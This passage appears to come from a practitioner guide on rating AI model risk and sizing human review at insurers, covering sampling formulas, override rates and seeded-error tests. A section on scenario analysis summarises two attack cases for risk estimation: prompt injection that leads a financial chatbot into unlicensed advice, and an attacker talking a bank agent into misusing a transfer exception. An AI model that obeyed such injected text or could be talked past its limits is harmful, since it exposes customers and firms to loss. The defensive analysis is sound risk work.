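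The same model error can do more or less harm depending on how the insurer uses the estimate. Suppose a driver's true expected cost is £1,900 and the GBM overestimates it by 9%, at £2,071. If the insurer uses the estimate only for an indicative quote, the error is a nuisance that disappears when the GLM calculates the real price. If the insurer uses it to set the premium, the driver pays at least £171 more. If the insurer refuses everyone with an estimate above £2,000, the driver gets no cover.

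The article's medium rating for premiums seems too low for this insurer. That rating relies on human oversight, but underwriters never see about 97% of the renewals, and the model prices policies with £63 million of annual claims. Medium would be easier to defend if an underwriter approved every premium. Even then, the insurer should record that review as a condition of the rating and rate the model again if it drops the review.

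The two high-rated uses also need different kinds of oversight. When the GBM sets premiums, an actuary can compare actual with expected claims for large groups. When it refuses applicants, the insurer never sees their claims, so people have to examine individual refusals. If the website turned away 1,000 people a year, an underwriter spending 15 minutes on each would need 250 hours, which the insurer could manage. The insurer should therefore keep the grades under all five headings, because reviewers can't tell from an overall rating of "high" which checks to make.

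### A drafting tool and a reserving model

An internal drafting tool may need a different rating for each use, even if a person reads everything it writes. If the insurer uses a large language model to tidy up meeting notes, the potential harm is low, so the rating is low. If staff use the same tool to explain to the reserving committee why reserves have moved, it could mislead people who are about to make a decision worth millions, so the insurer might rate that use as medium. A third use, drafting letters that tell customers why the insurer has refused their claims, would probably be rated high.

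*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a scheme for testing generative AI in companies, uses separate scales for autonomy and consequence, so a drafting assistant with little autonomy can still require thorough testing if the consequences are serious. At the lightest level of testing, the firm grades at least 100 outputs for fidelity. The strictest level includes independent validation, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and monitoring in use.

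A reserving model raises the opposite problem, because it hardly seems to affect customers, yet an insurer that sets aside too little for long enough may be unable to pay their claims. In a table of AI uses, EIOPA's expert group describes the main ethical issues of loss reserving as "negligible to the consumer", which is true of most reserving errors.

The potential harm to the insurer is enough on its own to give a reserving model a high rating. On the £100 million class of motor injury claims, two reasonable tail factors gave reserves that differed by £3 million. EIOPA's expert group argues that a model with no effect on consumers needs less attention to bias in its training data, but about as much human oversight as one that could seriously harm them. An actuary already sees every reserve, so a high rating mainly makes the review deeper, for example by having a second actuary choose the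 tail factor independently.

The rating also depends on how the model is used. If the actuary sets the reserve with the chain-ladder method and uses a neural network only to look for classes where the two give different results, a wrong answer from the network wastes an hour of her time. The network could then have a low rating, provided that she doesn't start to treat a matching result as proof that the reserve is right.

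### Should a small insurer do less?

Insurers and supervisors agree that oversight should be proportionate, but not on what it should be proportionate to. The AAE put this question to EIOPA. Solvency II refers to the nature, scale and complexity of an insurer's operations, which seems to favour small firms. EIOPA's earlier work on ethics was about harm to individuals. The AAE gave the example of a small insurer whose AI claims system could change policyholders' lives.

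In its final opinion, EIOPA cites the Solvency II wording but asks insurers to judge each system by its possible effect on customers and on the firm. The AAE has since recommended a "dual lens" that considers both the firm's characteristics and the effect on customers, but it does not say what to do when the two conflict.

Small firms have reason to worry about the cost of oversight. DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025) reports that some respondents feared EIOPA's repeated use of "should" would create implicit duties, especially for small businesses and low-risk systems. Other authorities take a firm's size into account. OSFI expects a firm's approach to reflect its size, business, strategy and risk profile, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions imposes risk management requirements*. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI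 risk evaluations* (2026), which covers AI developers rather than insurers, would weigh the burden of testing against a firm's capacity, but also consider how far the firm caused its own constraints. Under that test, an insurer that had recently dismissed its validators would have a weak case for not validating its models.

Harm is a better basis than size for setting the amount of oversight, because a driver wrongly refused by a small insurer is no better off than one wrongly refused by a large insurer. Size still matters, though. A small insurer usually affects fewer people, which is a fair reason for a lower grade under some of EIOPA's criteria, but it can also be less able to survive a mistake. A £2 million reserving error is 0.5% of the capital of an insurer with £400 million and 40% of the capital of one with £5 million, so the smaller insurer needs more oversight for the same error.

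What a reviewer has to find out about a model should therefore depend on the harm it could do, though the firm's size can influence how they do it. A large insurer might have a validation team, while a small one pays a consultant for a week. If the small insurer can't afford the consultant, it can limit how it uses the model, for example by sending every proposed refusal to an underwriter. If it can't afford that either, it shouldn't let a model refuse people.

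### Can oversight make up for a model that nobody understands?

EIOPA lets insurers use human oversight to compensate for limited explainability when they have no suitable alternative. One objection is that reviewers can't check what they don't understand. The Actuaries Institute warns that people who receive a recommendation without an explanation become "rubber stamps". In its reply to EIOPA, the AAE said its members would favour a clearer position, which might restrict unexplainable models in high-impact uses.

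This objection is right about checking a model's reasons, but a reviewer can sometimes check an outcome without knowing them. For example, when a language model records types of injury from claim notes, a claims handler can read a sample of the notes. If the model recorded a broken wrist but the note says an X-ray ruled one out, she knows the model is wrong. With text, images and videos, which are EIOPA's own examples, a person can often look at the same material and reach her own answer.

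Checking outcomes is harder for prices, because it requires about a year of claims from thousands of drivers. Until then, the insurer needs other protection, such as its rule that an underwriter sees any GBM price that differs from the GLM's by more than 25%.

The insurer never sees what claims automatically refused drivers would have made. It could accept a small random share of the people the model would refuse and track their claims, but with 20 such drivers a year it would take a long time to learn anything. Extra reviewers would not help much either unless they had information the model lacked. For this decision, the insurer should use a model whose workings an underwriter can follow, such as the GLM. EIOPA's condition that no suitable alternative exists leads to the same choice, since the insurer already has a GLM that works.

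Insurers still need to give reasons when a model's outcomes are good. A customer who asks why her price is high needs to know what raised it, and an insurer accused of indirect discrimination has to justify the variables it used. Past outcomes are also weak evidence of how a model will perform in new conditions, as the compulsory telematics box showed. Oversight can therefore make up for a model's opacity only where someone can find the right answer another way, soon enough to prevent serious harm, and where nobody is owed an explanation that the model can't provide.

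EIOPA's expert group recommends a second assessment once all the measures are in place, to decide whether the combination is sufficient. This is the right time to ask what the extra reviewer will compare the output with. If nobody can answer, paying for that reviewer does not give the insurer another control.

### How ratings go wrong

Nobody seems to have published a study of how often model risk ratings fail in practice, but three weaknesses are easy to foresee.

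The IAA notes that firms frequently rate models together with the models' owners, who know the most about how people use them. Owners also have the most to gain from a low rating, which spares them a validation and a committee meeting. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for rating AI agents, has the business owner assign an impact score from 1 to 10 and the chief risk officer countersign it.

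A countersignature is a weak check if the risk officer sees only the score. The owner of the motor model could give it a 4 and describe it as "supporting pricing decisions", which is true but leaves out that it sets the price for 97% of renewals. It would be better for the owner to supply facts, such as the number of customers, the annual premium and the share of outputs that a person sees, and for risk management to assign the rating. A false number is also easier to challenge later than an optimistic opinion.

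Another weakness is that many low-rated models can share one flaw. Suppose 30 small tools in different departments rely on the same language model to read claim notes. A new version begins to misread dates, and each tool causes an error of £50,000. No single error would justify more than a low rating, but together they come to £1.5 million. With yearly monitoring, months might pass before any department noticed, and the first to notice would have no reason to warn the other 29.

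The IAA points out that a few vendors may supply most generative AI models, so shared dependence on the same vendor could be common. The insurer's model inventory should list the data sources, software and outside models that each tool uses. Anything that many tools share should have its own owner and rating, with the rating based on the harm if all those tools failed together.

A model's uses can expand while its rating stays the same, and this may be the hardest weakness to notice. Suppose the insurer approves the GBM for indicative quotes, with a low rating and a yearly check. Six months later, the sales team starts to honour the indicative prices because customers complain when the real price is higher. Then a manager decides not to follow up enquiries whose expected cost is above £2,000. The insurer is now using the model to set premiums and refuse applicants, but nobody has changed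 its code, so the controls on model changes have not detected the new uses.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* recommends a new review when operational changes undermine the risk assessment's assumptions. According to Mondaq's *Model risk management for federally regulated financial institutions*, ratings under OSFI's guideline need continuing review, and firms may set written limits on how people use a model. The motor insurer could word its rating as "low, for non-binding quotes on our own website only".

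A written limit depends on people remembering it, so software should enforce it where possible. The insurer could have the GBM accept requests only from systems on an approved list. If the sales team wanted to connect its quotation system, someone in risk management would have to add that system to the list, and could rate the new use first. This would not stop a manager from reading a figure on one screen and acting on it elsewhere, so someone also has to visit the sales team once or twice a year and ask how they use the model's prices.

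## Can the amount of review be calculated?

A firm can calculate how much review it needs for work that a model repeats thousands of times, such as pricing renewals, if it has reasonable estimates of how often the model is wrong and how many errors its reviewers find. For one-off work such as setting a reserve, calculation mostly helps reviewers decide where to spend their time. The inputs below are invented unless credited to a named source.

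### How many outputs should people sample?

Suppose 1% of the motor insurer's renewal prices contain an error that an underwriter could recognise, such as a wrong car value. Call this error rate p, and call the reviewer's detection rate d. Reading one random case turns up an error only if the case contains one and the reviewer notices it, which has a probability of p × d. The chance of reading n independent cases and finding nothing is therefore (1 − pd)ⁿ, which gives:

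chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − pd). The same formula also works backwards. If a reviewer reads 300 cases and finds nothing, it gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

| Detection rate | Cases needed to find an error, if 1% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate after 300 cases with no findings |
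|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 498 | 1.7% |
| 40% | 748 | 2.5% |

The last column applies to the actuary who reads 300 random quotes a month. If she finds no errors, she might use the "rule of three", which puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of quotes she read, or 1% here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule assumes that the reviewer would notice every error. A reviewer who finds only 60% of errors has to divide the result by 0.6.

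People who write about AI review sometimes skip this step. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) simplifies its analysis by assuming that human reviewers are always right, and leaves their mistakes to future work. Veterinary tests miss some infected animals, so the formulas for detecting disease in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for missed cases. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures* uses the formula above to calculate how many samples to take when a farm may have foot-and-mouth disease.

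The detection rate has to be the rate for the type of error in question. Reviewers might detect the 9% overcharge on young drivers only 2% of the time, because it looks normal on any single quote. If they found no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 50%, so the sample would provide almost no evidence. Comparing actual with expected claims is the way to find that error.

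Someone also has to choose the error rate worth detecting, because no sample can prove that a model makes no errors. Vets call this rate the design prevalence (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). The choice greatly affects the workload. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calculates that showing an error rate to be below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free cases. If reviewers detected only 60% of errors, it would take 4,992.

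Meletis and colleagues also describe how to reduce the number of cases by testing mainly where infection is most likely. Suppose half of the pricing errors are in the 10% of renewals that involve modified or imported cars, and the error rate in that group is 5%. A reviewer who finds 60% of errors then needs only 99 cases for a 95% chance of finding one, instead of 498. But finding no errors in that group is little evidence about the other 90% of renewals, and if the insurer is wrong about where the errors are, it will have mostly checked the wrong cases.

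These formulas assume an unlimited number of cases, so they are inaccurate for small groups. Suppose two of an insurer's 40 reserves contain an error. An actuary who checks 20 of them and recognises any error they contain has a 76% chance of finding at least one, but the formula above gives 64%. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* sets out a version by Cameron and Baldock that allows for both small groups and missed cases. In that version, an actuary who checks all 40 reserves but has only a 60% chance of spotting each error has an 84% chance of finding at least one.

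The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors, warns in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor may examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement. The standard adds that sampling recorded items cannot reveal items that nobody recorded (the paragraph on this changes on 15 December 2026). If a data extract leaves out a month of claims, reading more of the extract won't reveal them. The reviewer has to start from another source, such as the payments in the insurer's bank records.

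### When is a review worth its cost?

Reviewing a case produces a gain if the reviewer finds and corrects an error, and a loss if she changes something that was right. Review pays when:

p × d × L > cost of the reviewer's time + harm from wrong overrides

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are wrong, a reviewer detects 60% of these errors, and correcting an error prevents a loss (L) of £5,000. Review then saves an average of 1% × 60% × £5,000 = £30 a case. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs, at a cost of £500 each, these changes lose an average of 99% × 2% × £500 = £9.90 a case. That leaves £20.10 a case to pay for the reviewer's time. At £60 an hour, she can spend about 20 minutes on each case before the review costs more than it saves.

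Lonkar derives the same rule in another form. Review is worthwhile if the error rate before review is higher than the rate afterwards plus the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. In the example, the reviewer misses errors in 0.4% of cases. She also wrongly overrides the model in 1.98% of cases, but these mistakes do a tenth of the harm, so they count as about 0.2%. Review therefore lowers the weighted error rate from 1% to about 0.6%. Multiplying this reduction of 0.4 percentage points by the £5,000 loss again gives about £20 per case.

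The result is sensitive to the error rate. If a review takes the underwriter 15 minutes and costs £15, it saves money only when more than about 0.83% of cases contain an error. Below about 0.33%, or one case in 300, review would lose money even if her time were free, because her wrong overrides would cost more than the errors she caught. An insurer that replaces a poor model with a much better one and keeps the same reviewers could start losing money on review without noticing.

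The loss is often the hardest number to estimate. The insurer can instead use the formula to calculate the smallest loss that would justify the review, which is £4,150 in this case. The managers then only need to agree on whether a typical error costs more or less than that. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar calculation for AI tools that save time but let through more errors. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and adds three errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to put right.

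Lijo also calculates how long a reviewer should spend on each piece of work. The model assumes that the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that slips through leads to ten hours of lost time. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes checking a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong, and about four minutes on one with a 2% chance. If the chance is below 0.85%, checking isn't worthwhile.

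A better model may not reduce released errors. In both the 10% and the 2% cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer of the better model sensibly checks less. The firm gets faster work of the same quality. To get more accurate work, it has to make errors easier to find, for example by having an AI agent link each figure in a reserving report to the calculation behind it. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and nobody has tested it on actuaries.

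An insurer can save time by reviewing only the cases with a high enough chance of error. Some AI tools state how confident they are in each output, which could help to select those cases. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested this on six kinds of document work from financial services, using mostly synthetic documents. People had to review everything when a tool gave no confidence, but only about 49% of the output when it cited its sources and stated its confidence. With that reduced review, the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 tests. On summaries of long documents, however, the stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones. An insurer should run this test on its own work before it lets reviewers skip any output.

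Even when the calculation favours a review, the insurer needs enough people to do it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time available. The motor insurer refers 24 renewals a day, which at 15 minutes each is six hours' work and fits into one underwriter's seven-hour day. If referrals double, she has 12 hours of work. She can leave 20 of the 48 cases unread or spend less than nine minutes on each, and either way the insurer catches a smaller share of the errors. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who had less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

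### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 40% × 40% = 16% of errors. But if the second reviewer finds only a fifth of the errors the first one missed, together they miss 40% × 80% = 32%, so the second reviewer reduces the misses by 8 percentage points instead of 24.

This can easily happen even when both reviewers are good. Suppose 70 of 100 errors show up in the pricing data and the other 30 only in the original claim files. Both reviewers see only the pricing data, and each finds 60 of the 70 errors there. If the second reviewer finds six in seven of the 10 that the first one missed, about 31 errors remain, and 30 of them are in files that neither reviewer opened. More reviewers with the same data could never get the number below 30. Giving the second reviewer the claim files would do far more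 good, even if she were less skilled than the first.

For most individual prices, one reviewer is enough, because a second would not save more than she costs. With the earlier figures of a 1% error rate and a £5,000 loss, a second reviewer saves £12 a case if her misses are independent of the first reviewer's, and £4 if they are not. If she makes as many wrong overrides as the first reviewer, those cost £9.90 a case. That leaves about £2 if her misses are independent, enough to pay for two minutes of her time. If they are not, she loses money even before her pay is counted.

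Automatic checks can share blind spots too. In Ahuja's study, having the same AI tool check its own answers did not detectably improve accuracy and took more than twice as long as using the tool without that check. The study also ran several layers of automatic checks on its own results. Every layer passed, even though an error in one answer key had made two models lose marks for correct answers. Someone eventually noticed that a result looked implausible. This is a single incident, but an insurer could have the same problem if a model, its validator and its monitoring program all relied on one faulty claims table.

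How the layers of review fit together also matters. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of US food assistance payments, where an AI flags suspicious cases, people try to correct those, and ordinary reviewers look at cases without a flag. In the baseline, people corrected 80% of the real errors that the AI flagged. When that share was 60%, the combined system met its target in 24 jurisdictions, and when it was 100%, in 27. Failed corrections did more damage than missed flags, because flagged cases got no second look, while unflagged cases could still go to an ordinary reviewer. An insurer with a similar system should therefore have a second person check a few of the flagged cases that its underwriters have already cleared.

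### Which judgements in a reserve deserve the most time?

An insurer sets the reserve for motor injury claims once a quarter, and nobody will know the right amount for years. Without many similar cases to count, the actuary has no usable error rate, but she can still calculate how much a different choice at each judgement point would change the reserve.

In the earlier reserving example, an AI agent projected total claims of £100 million and chose a tail factor of 1.02, which gave a reserve of £22 million. The actuary can replace one choice at a time with a reasonable alternative and rerun the calculation:

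| Judgement point | Agent's choice | Alternative | Change in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail factor | 1.02 | 1.05 | +£3.0m |
| £2m of possible duplicate payments on 2025 accidents | Keep | Delete | −£2.2m |
| Growth in the third year | 1.25 | 1.30 | +£2.1m |
| Growth in the second year | 1.60 | 1.65 | +£0.8m |
| Growth in the fourth year | 1.040 | 1.045 | +£0.4m |

If £1 million is the smallest change that would matter to the accounts, she should examine the first three choices herself. This follows the logic of the PCAOB's standard, which allows auditors to examine individually any item that could exceed the tolerable misstatement on its own and sample from the rest. She could look at the two smaller choices briefly each quarter or alternate between them.

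The reviewer shouldn't prioritize choices only by the size of their effect. She can settle whether the payments are duplicates in ten minutes by asking the claims department, so she should do that first. Checking the tail factor could take days and still leave some doubt. She should also give more attention to a choice the agent has changed since last quarter than to one that has been stable and matched later payments.

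The alternatives need as much thought as the choices. If the agent had proposed 1.03 as the alternative tail factor, the effect would have been only £1 million, and the most important judgement in the reserve would have ranked third. The actuary should therefore set the ranges herself, or at least ask where they came from.

Testing one choice at a time can also hide a combined effect. If the agent was too optimistic about the tail factor and all three growth factors, using all four alternatives together would raise the reserve by £6.4 million. Someone should run that combination too, particularly if the same agent made all the choices. The ranking covers only listed choices, so it would not include an error such as a missing month of claims, which nobody chose to leave out.

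### Estimating the value of controls for a whole scenario

Some failures are too unusual to assess by sampling and too complicated to summarise in a single loss figure. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, September 2026) adapts FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a cyber security framework, for such failures. The method follows one possible failure through five stages. The paper presents this as better than the usual grid of likelihood against impact, which can give the same colour to risks of very different sizes.

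Its first example is a financial firm's chatbot. A customer uses prompt injection, meaning text written to make the chatbot ignore its instructions, and gets financial advice that the firm has no licence to give:

| Stage | Question | The paper's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | What could start a loss? | 2 to 5 attempts a month |
| 2. Vulnerability | Why might it succeed? | Weak filters on what goes in and comes out; rated high |
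| 3. Loss event | What would go wrong? | The customer acts on the advice and is worse off; 10% to 25% chance a quarter |
| 4. Loss distribution | What would it cost? | A$500,000 to A$5 million, usually near the lower end |
| 5. Controls | What would reduce the chance or the cost? | With better filters, human review of flagged conversations and regular attack tests, a 1% to 3% chance a quarter and a cost of A$100,000 to A$1 million |

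The paper gives its results as ranges, which a firm can convert into an expected yearly cost. Without the controls, the middle of the range is 17.5% a quarter, or about 0.7 incidents a year. If the average incident costs A$1.5 million, the expected cost is A$1.05 million a year. With the controls, the middle is 2% a quarter, or 0.08 incidents a year, and the expected cost is A$24,000 if the average incident costs A$300,000. The controls therefore save about A$1.03 million a year. The uncertainty is large, since the ends of the paper's ranges give yearly costs from A$200,000 to A$5 million without the controls and from A$4,000 to A$120,000 with them.

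This total doesn't show whether human review is worth its cost, because the paper estimates the effect of all the controls together. The firm also has to estimate the cost of incidents with every control except human review. Suppose the chance of an incident would then be 4% a quarter and the average incident would cost A$400,000. The expected cost would be 4 × 0.04 × A$400,000 = A$64,000 a year, so human review saves A$40,000 a year. If the reviewers cost A$60,000 a year, the firm should consider reviewing fewer conversations, even though all the controls together save over a million. Human review would be worth much more if the filters were poor, so the firm should repeat the calculation whenever it changes them.

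The method also makes it easy to estimate the effect of a control failing. The paper's second example is a bank's AI agent that can transfer money, with a fixed limit that the agent can't override. The bank might build an exception for customers in hardship who call outside business hours, and an attacker might talk the agent into using it. Losses could then rise to nearly what they would be without controls. For the chatbot, a 10% chance that the controls aren't working in a given year would raise the expected cost from A$24,000 to about A$127,000. That assumption affects the expected cost more than anything in the detailed estimate, so the firm should spend some of its review time checking that the controls still work.

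The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute also warn that errors increase with volume. If the chatbot handles three times as many conversations and nothing else changes, the firm should expect about three times as many incidents. The amount of review that was adequate at launch may therefore be too little a year later.

The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and a firm with no record of such incidents would have to guess most of its own numbers. The calculation is still useful for comparing two options under the same guesses, but it is much weaker as evidence that the remaining risk is A$24,000.

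### Where the calculations can mislead

The error rate and the detection rate are usually uncertain, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. In the renewal example, suppose the insurer knows only that 0.5% to 2% of prices are wrong and that its underwriters find 40% to 70% of those errors. Review is then worth anywhere from about 5p to about £60 a case, which would justify anything from no review to an hour on each case. An insurer in this position should first measure the two rates, perhaps by having a second team examine a few hundred cases thoroughly.

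Using a cautious figure does not solve this problem. After 300 clean cases at a 60% detection rate, the highest plausible error rate is 1.7%. If the insurer puts that rate into the value formula, review appears to gain £50 a case, up from the original £30, even though the clean sample suggests that errors may be rarer than the insurer thought. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such upper limits can backfire in decisions about costs. It recommends giving a best estimate based on everything known, along with its uncertainty.

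If the insurer has to guess the error rate, it should guess high. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks a draft is ten times more reliable than it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes a draft, including the losses from missed errors. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven minutes. The paper also tested an AI reviewer that had nine figures to check in each brief. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. People may react less strongly, but an underwriter who hears that a new model is "99.9% accurate" will probably check less too.

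When errors come in groups, a sample is less informative than it looks. Lonkar gives the example of invoices that share one supplier's template and so are likely to be right or wrong together. Suppose the actuary's 300 quotes come from 30 brokers, ten from each, and a fault in a broker's software affects all of its quotes. She has in effect checked 30 brokers rather than 300 quotes. Even if she misses nothing, up to 9.5% of brokers could plausibly have a fault. A better sample would take fewer quotes from each of many more brokers.

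Expected losses also understate the harm from rare disasters. Suppose a fault in a capital model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a £20 million loss, and the insurer has £15 million of capital. The expected loss is £20,000 a year, so a £30,000 yearly review would cost more than it saves on average, even if it always found the fault. But the loss would bankrupt the insurer, and its customers would bear part of the cost. A probability such as 1 in 1,000 is also little more than a guess. The firm should decide in advance which losses it can't survive, and review the models that could cause them even if the review costs more than it is expected to save.

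Unfairness is even harder to include, partly because the insurer may profit from it. The 9% overcharge on young drivers is profitable, so if only the insurer's losses are counted, the error has a negative cost and review appears wasteful. Counting the drivers' losses too would correct this, but would still leave some things out. A customer who pays £22 more because a neighbourhood score stands in for her ethnicity has suffered more than a financial harm, and the law may forbid the practice however small the amount.

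Giving fairness a weight in an overall score doesn't protect customers either, because good results elsewhere can hide a bad one, as they can in an averaged risk rating. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical measure, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a breach. For the motor insurer, one limit might be that no variable may raise prices in areas with large ethnic minority populations unless a named person has justified it. People have to set that limit, but the formulas can then help the insurer find the cheapest way to meet it.

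## How can a firm tell whether its oversight works?

A firm can test its oversight by checking whether reviewers find errors the firm already knows about, and whether their decisions change the final price, reserve or launch date. Records of completed reviews are weaker evidence, because a person can sign off a reserve without examining it.

Managers' confidence is even weaker evidence. In August 2025, 419 directors, executives and other decision-makers answered an Australian survey about AI, including 27 who worked in financial services. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute report that 20 of those 27 (74%) rated their organisation's management of AI risks as effective, but only 12 (44%) knew of any risk assessment of the organisation's own AI uses. So at least eight rated the risk management as effective without knowing of any such assessment.

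The sample is small and leans towards larger organisations, and the paper treats the results only as a rough guide. Even if the 27 were a random sample, the true share behind the 74% could be anywhere from about 55% to 87%. The survey also asked which controls people were aware of, so some firms may have had controls the respondent didn't know about, though these would do little to justify the respondent's confidence.

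In late 2025 APRA, the Australian regulator, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds and found that they relied on samples and one-off checks to test their AI. Few monitored their models continuously for problems such as drift. Many risk and audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI, and boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. APRA's letter doesn't give the number of firms with each weakness, but a supervisor's findings are better evidence than executives' ratings of their own firms.

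### Override rates

The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers replace. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute believe that review that never produces an override or correction is "almost certainly not working as intended", and advise firms to investigate implausibly low rates.

A firm needs a rough estimate of the expected override rate before it can call an observed rate implausible. Suppose 1% of the motor insurer's quotes contain a recognisable error and its reviewer finds 60% of those. She should then override about 0.6% of the quotes she reads. If she reads 300 a month, she will have nothing to override in about one month in six, even though she is doing her job well. At the same rates, the chance of a whole year without an override is practically zero, so that result would be implausible.

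A reviewer's override rate doesn't show how many errors she misses. If 1% of quotes are wrong and she finds 60% of the errors, she overrides 0.6% of quotes and 0.4% go out with an error. If 6% are wrong and she finds only a tenth of the errors, she again overrides 0.6%, but 5.4% go out with an error.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may be making pointless changes. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because underwriters who are behind will adjust prices by trivial amounts, such as £5, to meet it.

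### Overrides that later prove right

It would be better to know how many overrides were correct. A firm can find this out quickly for simple data errors. If an underwriter suspects that a £15,000 car was entered as £150,000, she can phone the customer.

Prices take longer to check, because one driver's claims are almost no evidence of whether his price was right. Suppose underwriters raised the expected cost of 400 modified cars from the GBM's £600 each to £750. This raised the expected total from £240,000 to £300,000, and actual claims came to £290,000. The underwriters' total was closer, but the GBM could easily have been right and the year unlucky. Its total corresponds to only about 48 claims, if a claim costs £5,000 on average. With claim sizes as variable as in the earlier validation example, that total would typically vary by about 32%, or £77,000, by chance. The insurer should therefore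 combine several years before judging either estimate.

In reserving, an actuary can sometimes use early payments to partly check a change she made to a growth factor, though not a change to a tail factor. If she raised the second-year growth factor from 1.60 to 1.65 on £12 million of payments, she expects £7.8 million to be paid in the next year instead of £7.2 million. A result of £7.7 million would support her change, unless the claims department had started to pay faster.

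This measure also leaves out every error the reviewer accepted. A reviewer who makes five overrides, all correct, gets a perfect score even if she missed 95 other errors.

### Review time

If an AI agent stops at 60 judgement points and the reviewer has two hours, the reviewer can spend an average of two minutes on each. That is enough time to notice a misplaced decimal point in a factor, but not to compare a tail factor with the claims handlers' estimates.

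The average time per choice does not show whether the reviewer divided her time sensibly. If she has two hours for 60 choices and spends 15 minutes on each of the five largest, she has 45 minutes left for the other 55, or about 49 seconds each. That may be reasonable if those 55 could hardly change the reserve. A firm should therefore record the time spent on each judgement point and compare it with the amount of money involved.

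*Who Signs the Opinion?* suggests minimum review times and presumes that a steady fall in review time means weaker review, unless the firm can document an improvement in the system. This is a fair starting point, but reviewers also get faster as they learn where to look, and they can meet a minimum by leaving a file open. The firm would learn more from a log of what reviewers did, such as whether they opened the claims files or tried a different factor.

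### Time from alert to action

For a running model, the firm can measure how long people take to respond to an alert. Suppose the vehicle data feed fails at 9:00 on a Saturday. The duty manager gets an alert at 9:10, opens it at 11:00, decides to switch to the GLM at noon, and has it running by 12:30. At a loss of £50,000 a day, the three and a half hours between the failure and the completed switch cost about £7,300.

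She missed her two-hour deadline by 50 minutes. The separate times show that the alert sat unread for nearly two hours and that she then took one hour to decide. The insurer needs a louder phone alarm or a second person on call, and training her to decide faster would achieve little.

Averages are misleading here too. If 19 alerts take a day each to resolve and another takes 40 days, the average is about three days, which looks fine. At £50,000 a day, the 40-day delay could have cost £2 million. The insurer should also report the longest delay and check a few alerts closed as "no action needed", because closing alerts without acting on them is the quickest way to improve the figures.

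Response times also leave out faults that never triggered an alert. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute consider supervision of a running system appropriate only if monitoring can detect errors faster than they build up and people can step in before harm occurs. The time from the start of a fault to the response therefore matters more than the time from the alert.

### Errors found downstream

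Other people often find errors that reviewers missed. An auditor might find a missing month of claims, or a customer might complain about a wrong postcode. The firm should trace each error back to the review point where a reviewer could have caught it.

If reviewers found 30 errors in a year and other people later found 10 more, the reviewers appear to have caught 75%. But if another 20 errors were never found, the reviewers caught only 50%. The number of errors found later can also rise for a good reason, such as when a complaints team starts reporting pricing faults to the actuaries.

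A firm can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by having a second team re-examine a random sample without seeing the first team's findings. If the second team finds 20 errors and the first team had found 12 of them, the first team's detection rate is roughly 60%. This estimate will be too high if both teams tend to miss the same errors.

### How to run a seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, the firm plants known errors in work under review and counts how many the reviewers find. Unlike the other measures, it starts from a known number of errors. For the reserving agent in the earlier example, it might work like this:

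1. An actuary from outside the review team chooses 20 errors, mostly ones the firm has made before, and all large enough to matter. They might include a tail factor that contradicts the handlers' estimates, a deleted month of payments, and a failed analysis that the report doesn't mention.
2. She records the correct values and gives the list to internal audit.
3. She plants the errors in copies of the work and reruns every calculation, so that the totals still agree.
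4. She spreads the copies over several months of normal work. She also adds some unusual choices that are correct, to see whether reviewers raise false alarms.
5. The reviewers know that the firm runs such tests, but not when.
6. Internal audit tells a reviewer about a planted error as soon as she reports it, or once she has signed off the copy without finding it. She then reviews the correct version.
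7. The firm counts the results for each type of error and asks why the reviewers missed the ones they did.

A planted error must never reach the accounts or a customer. The altered copies should have no connection to the ledger, and software should block the release of any file on internal audit's list of them. Pricing tests can use invented customers so that nobody can buy a policy at the wrong price. At least two people should hold the list, in case one is ill on the day the accounts close. The test should end several days before the close, and someone should then confirm that the reserve matches the figure from the untouched version to the penny.

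Internal audit can run much of this without specialist AI skills, which helps with one of the weaknesses APRA found. An experienced reserving actuary still has to invent the errors, because an auditor may think a mistake is plausible when any actuary would spot it.

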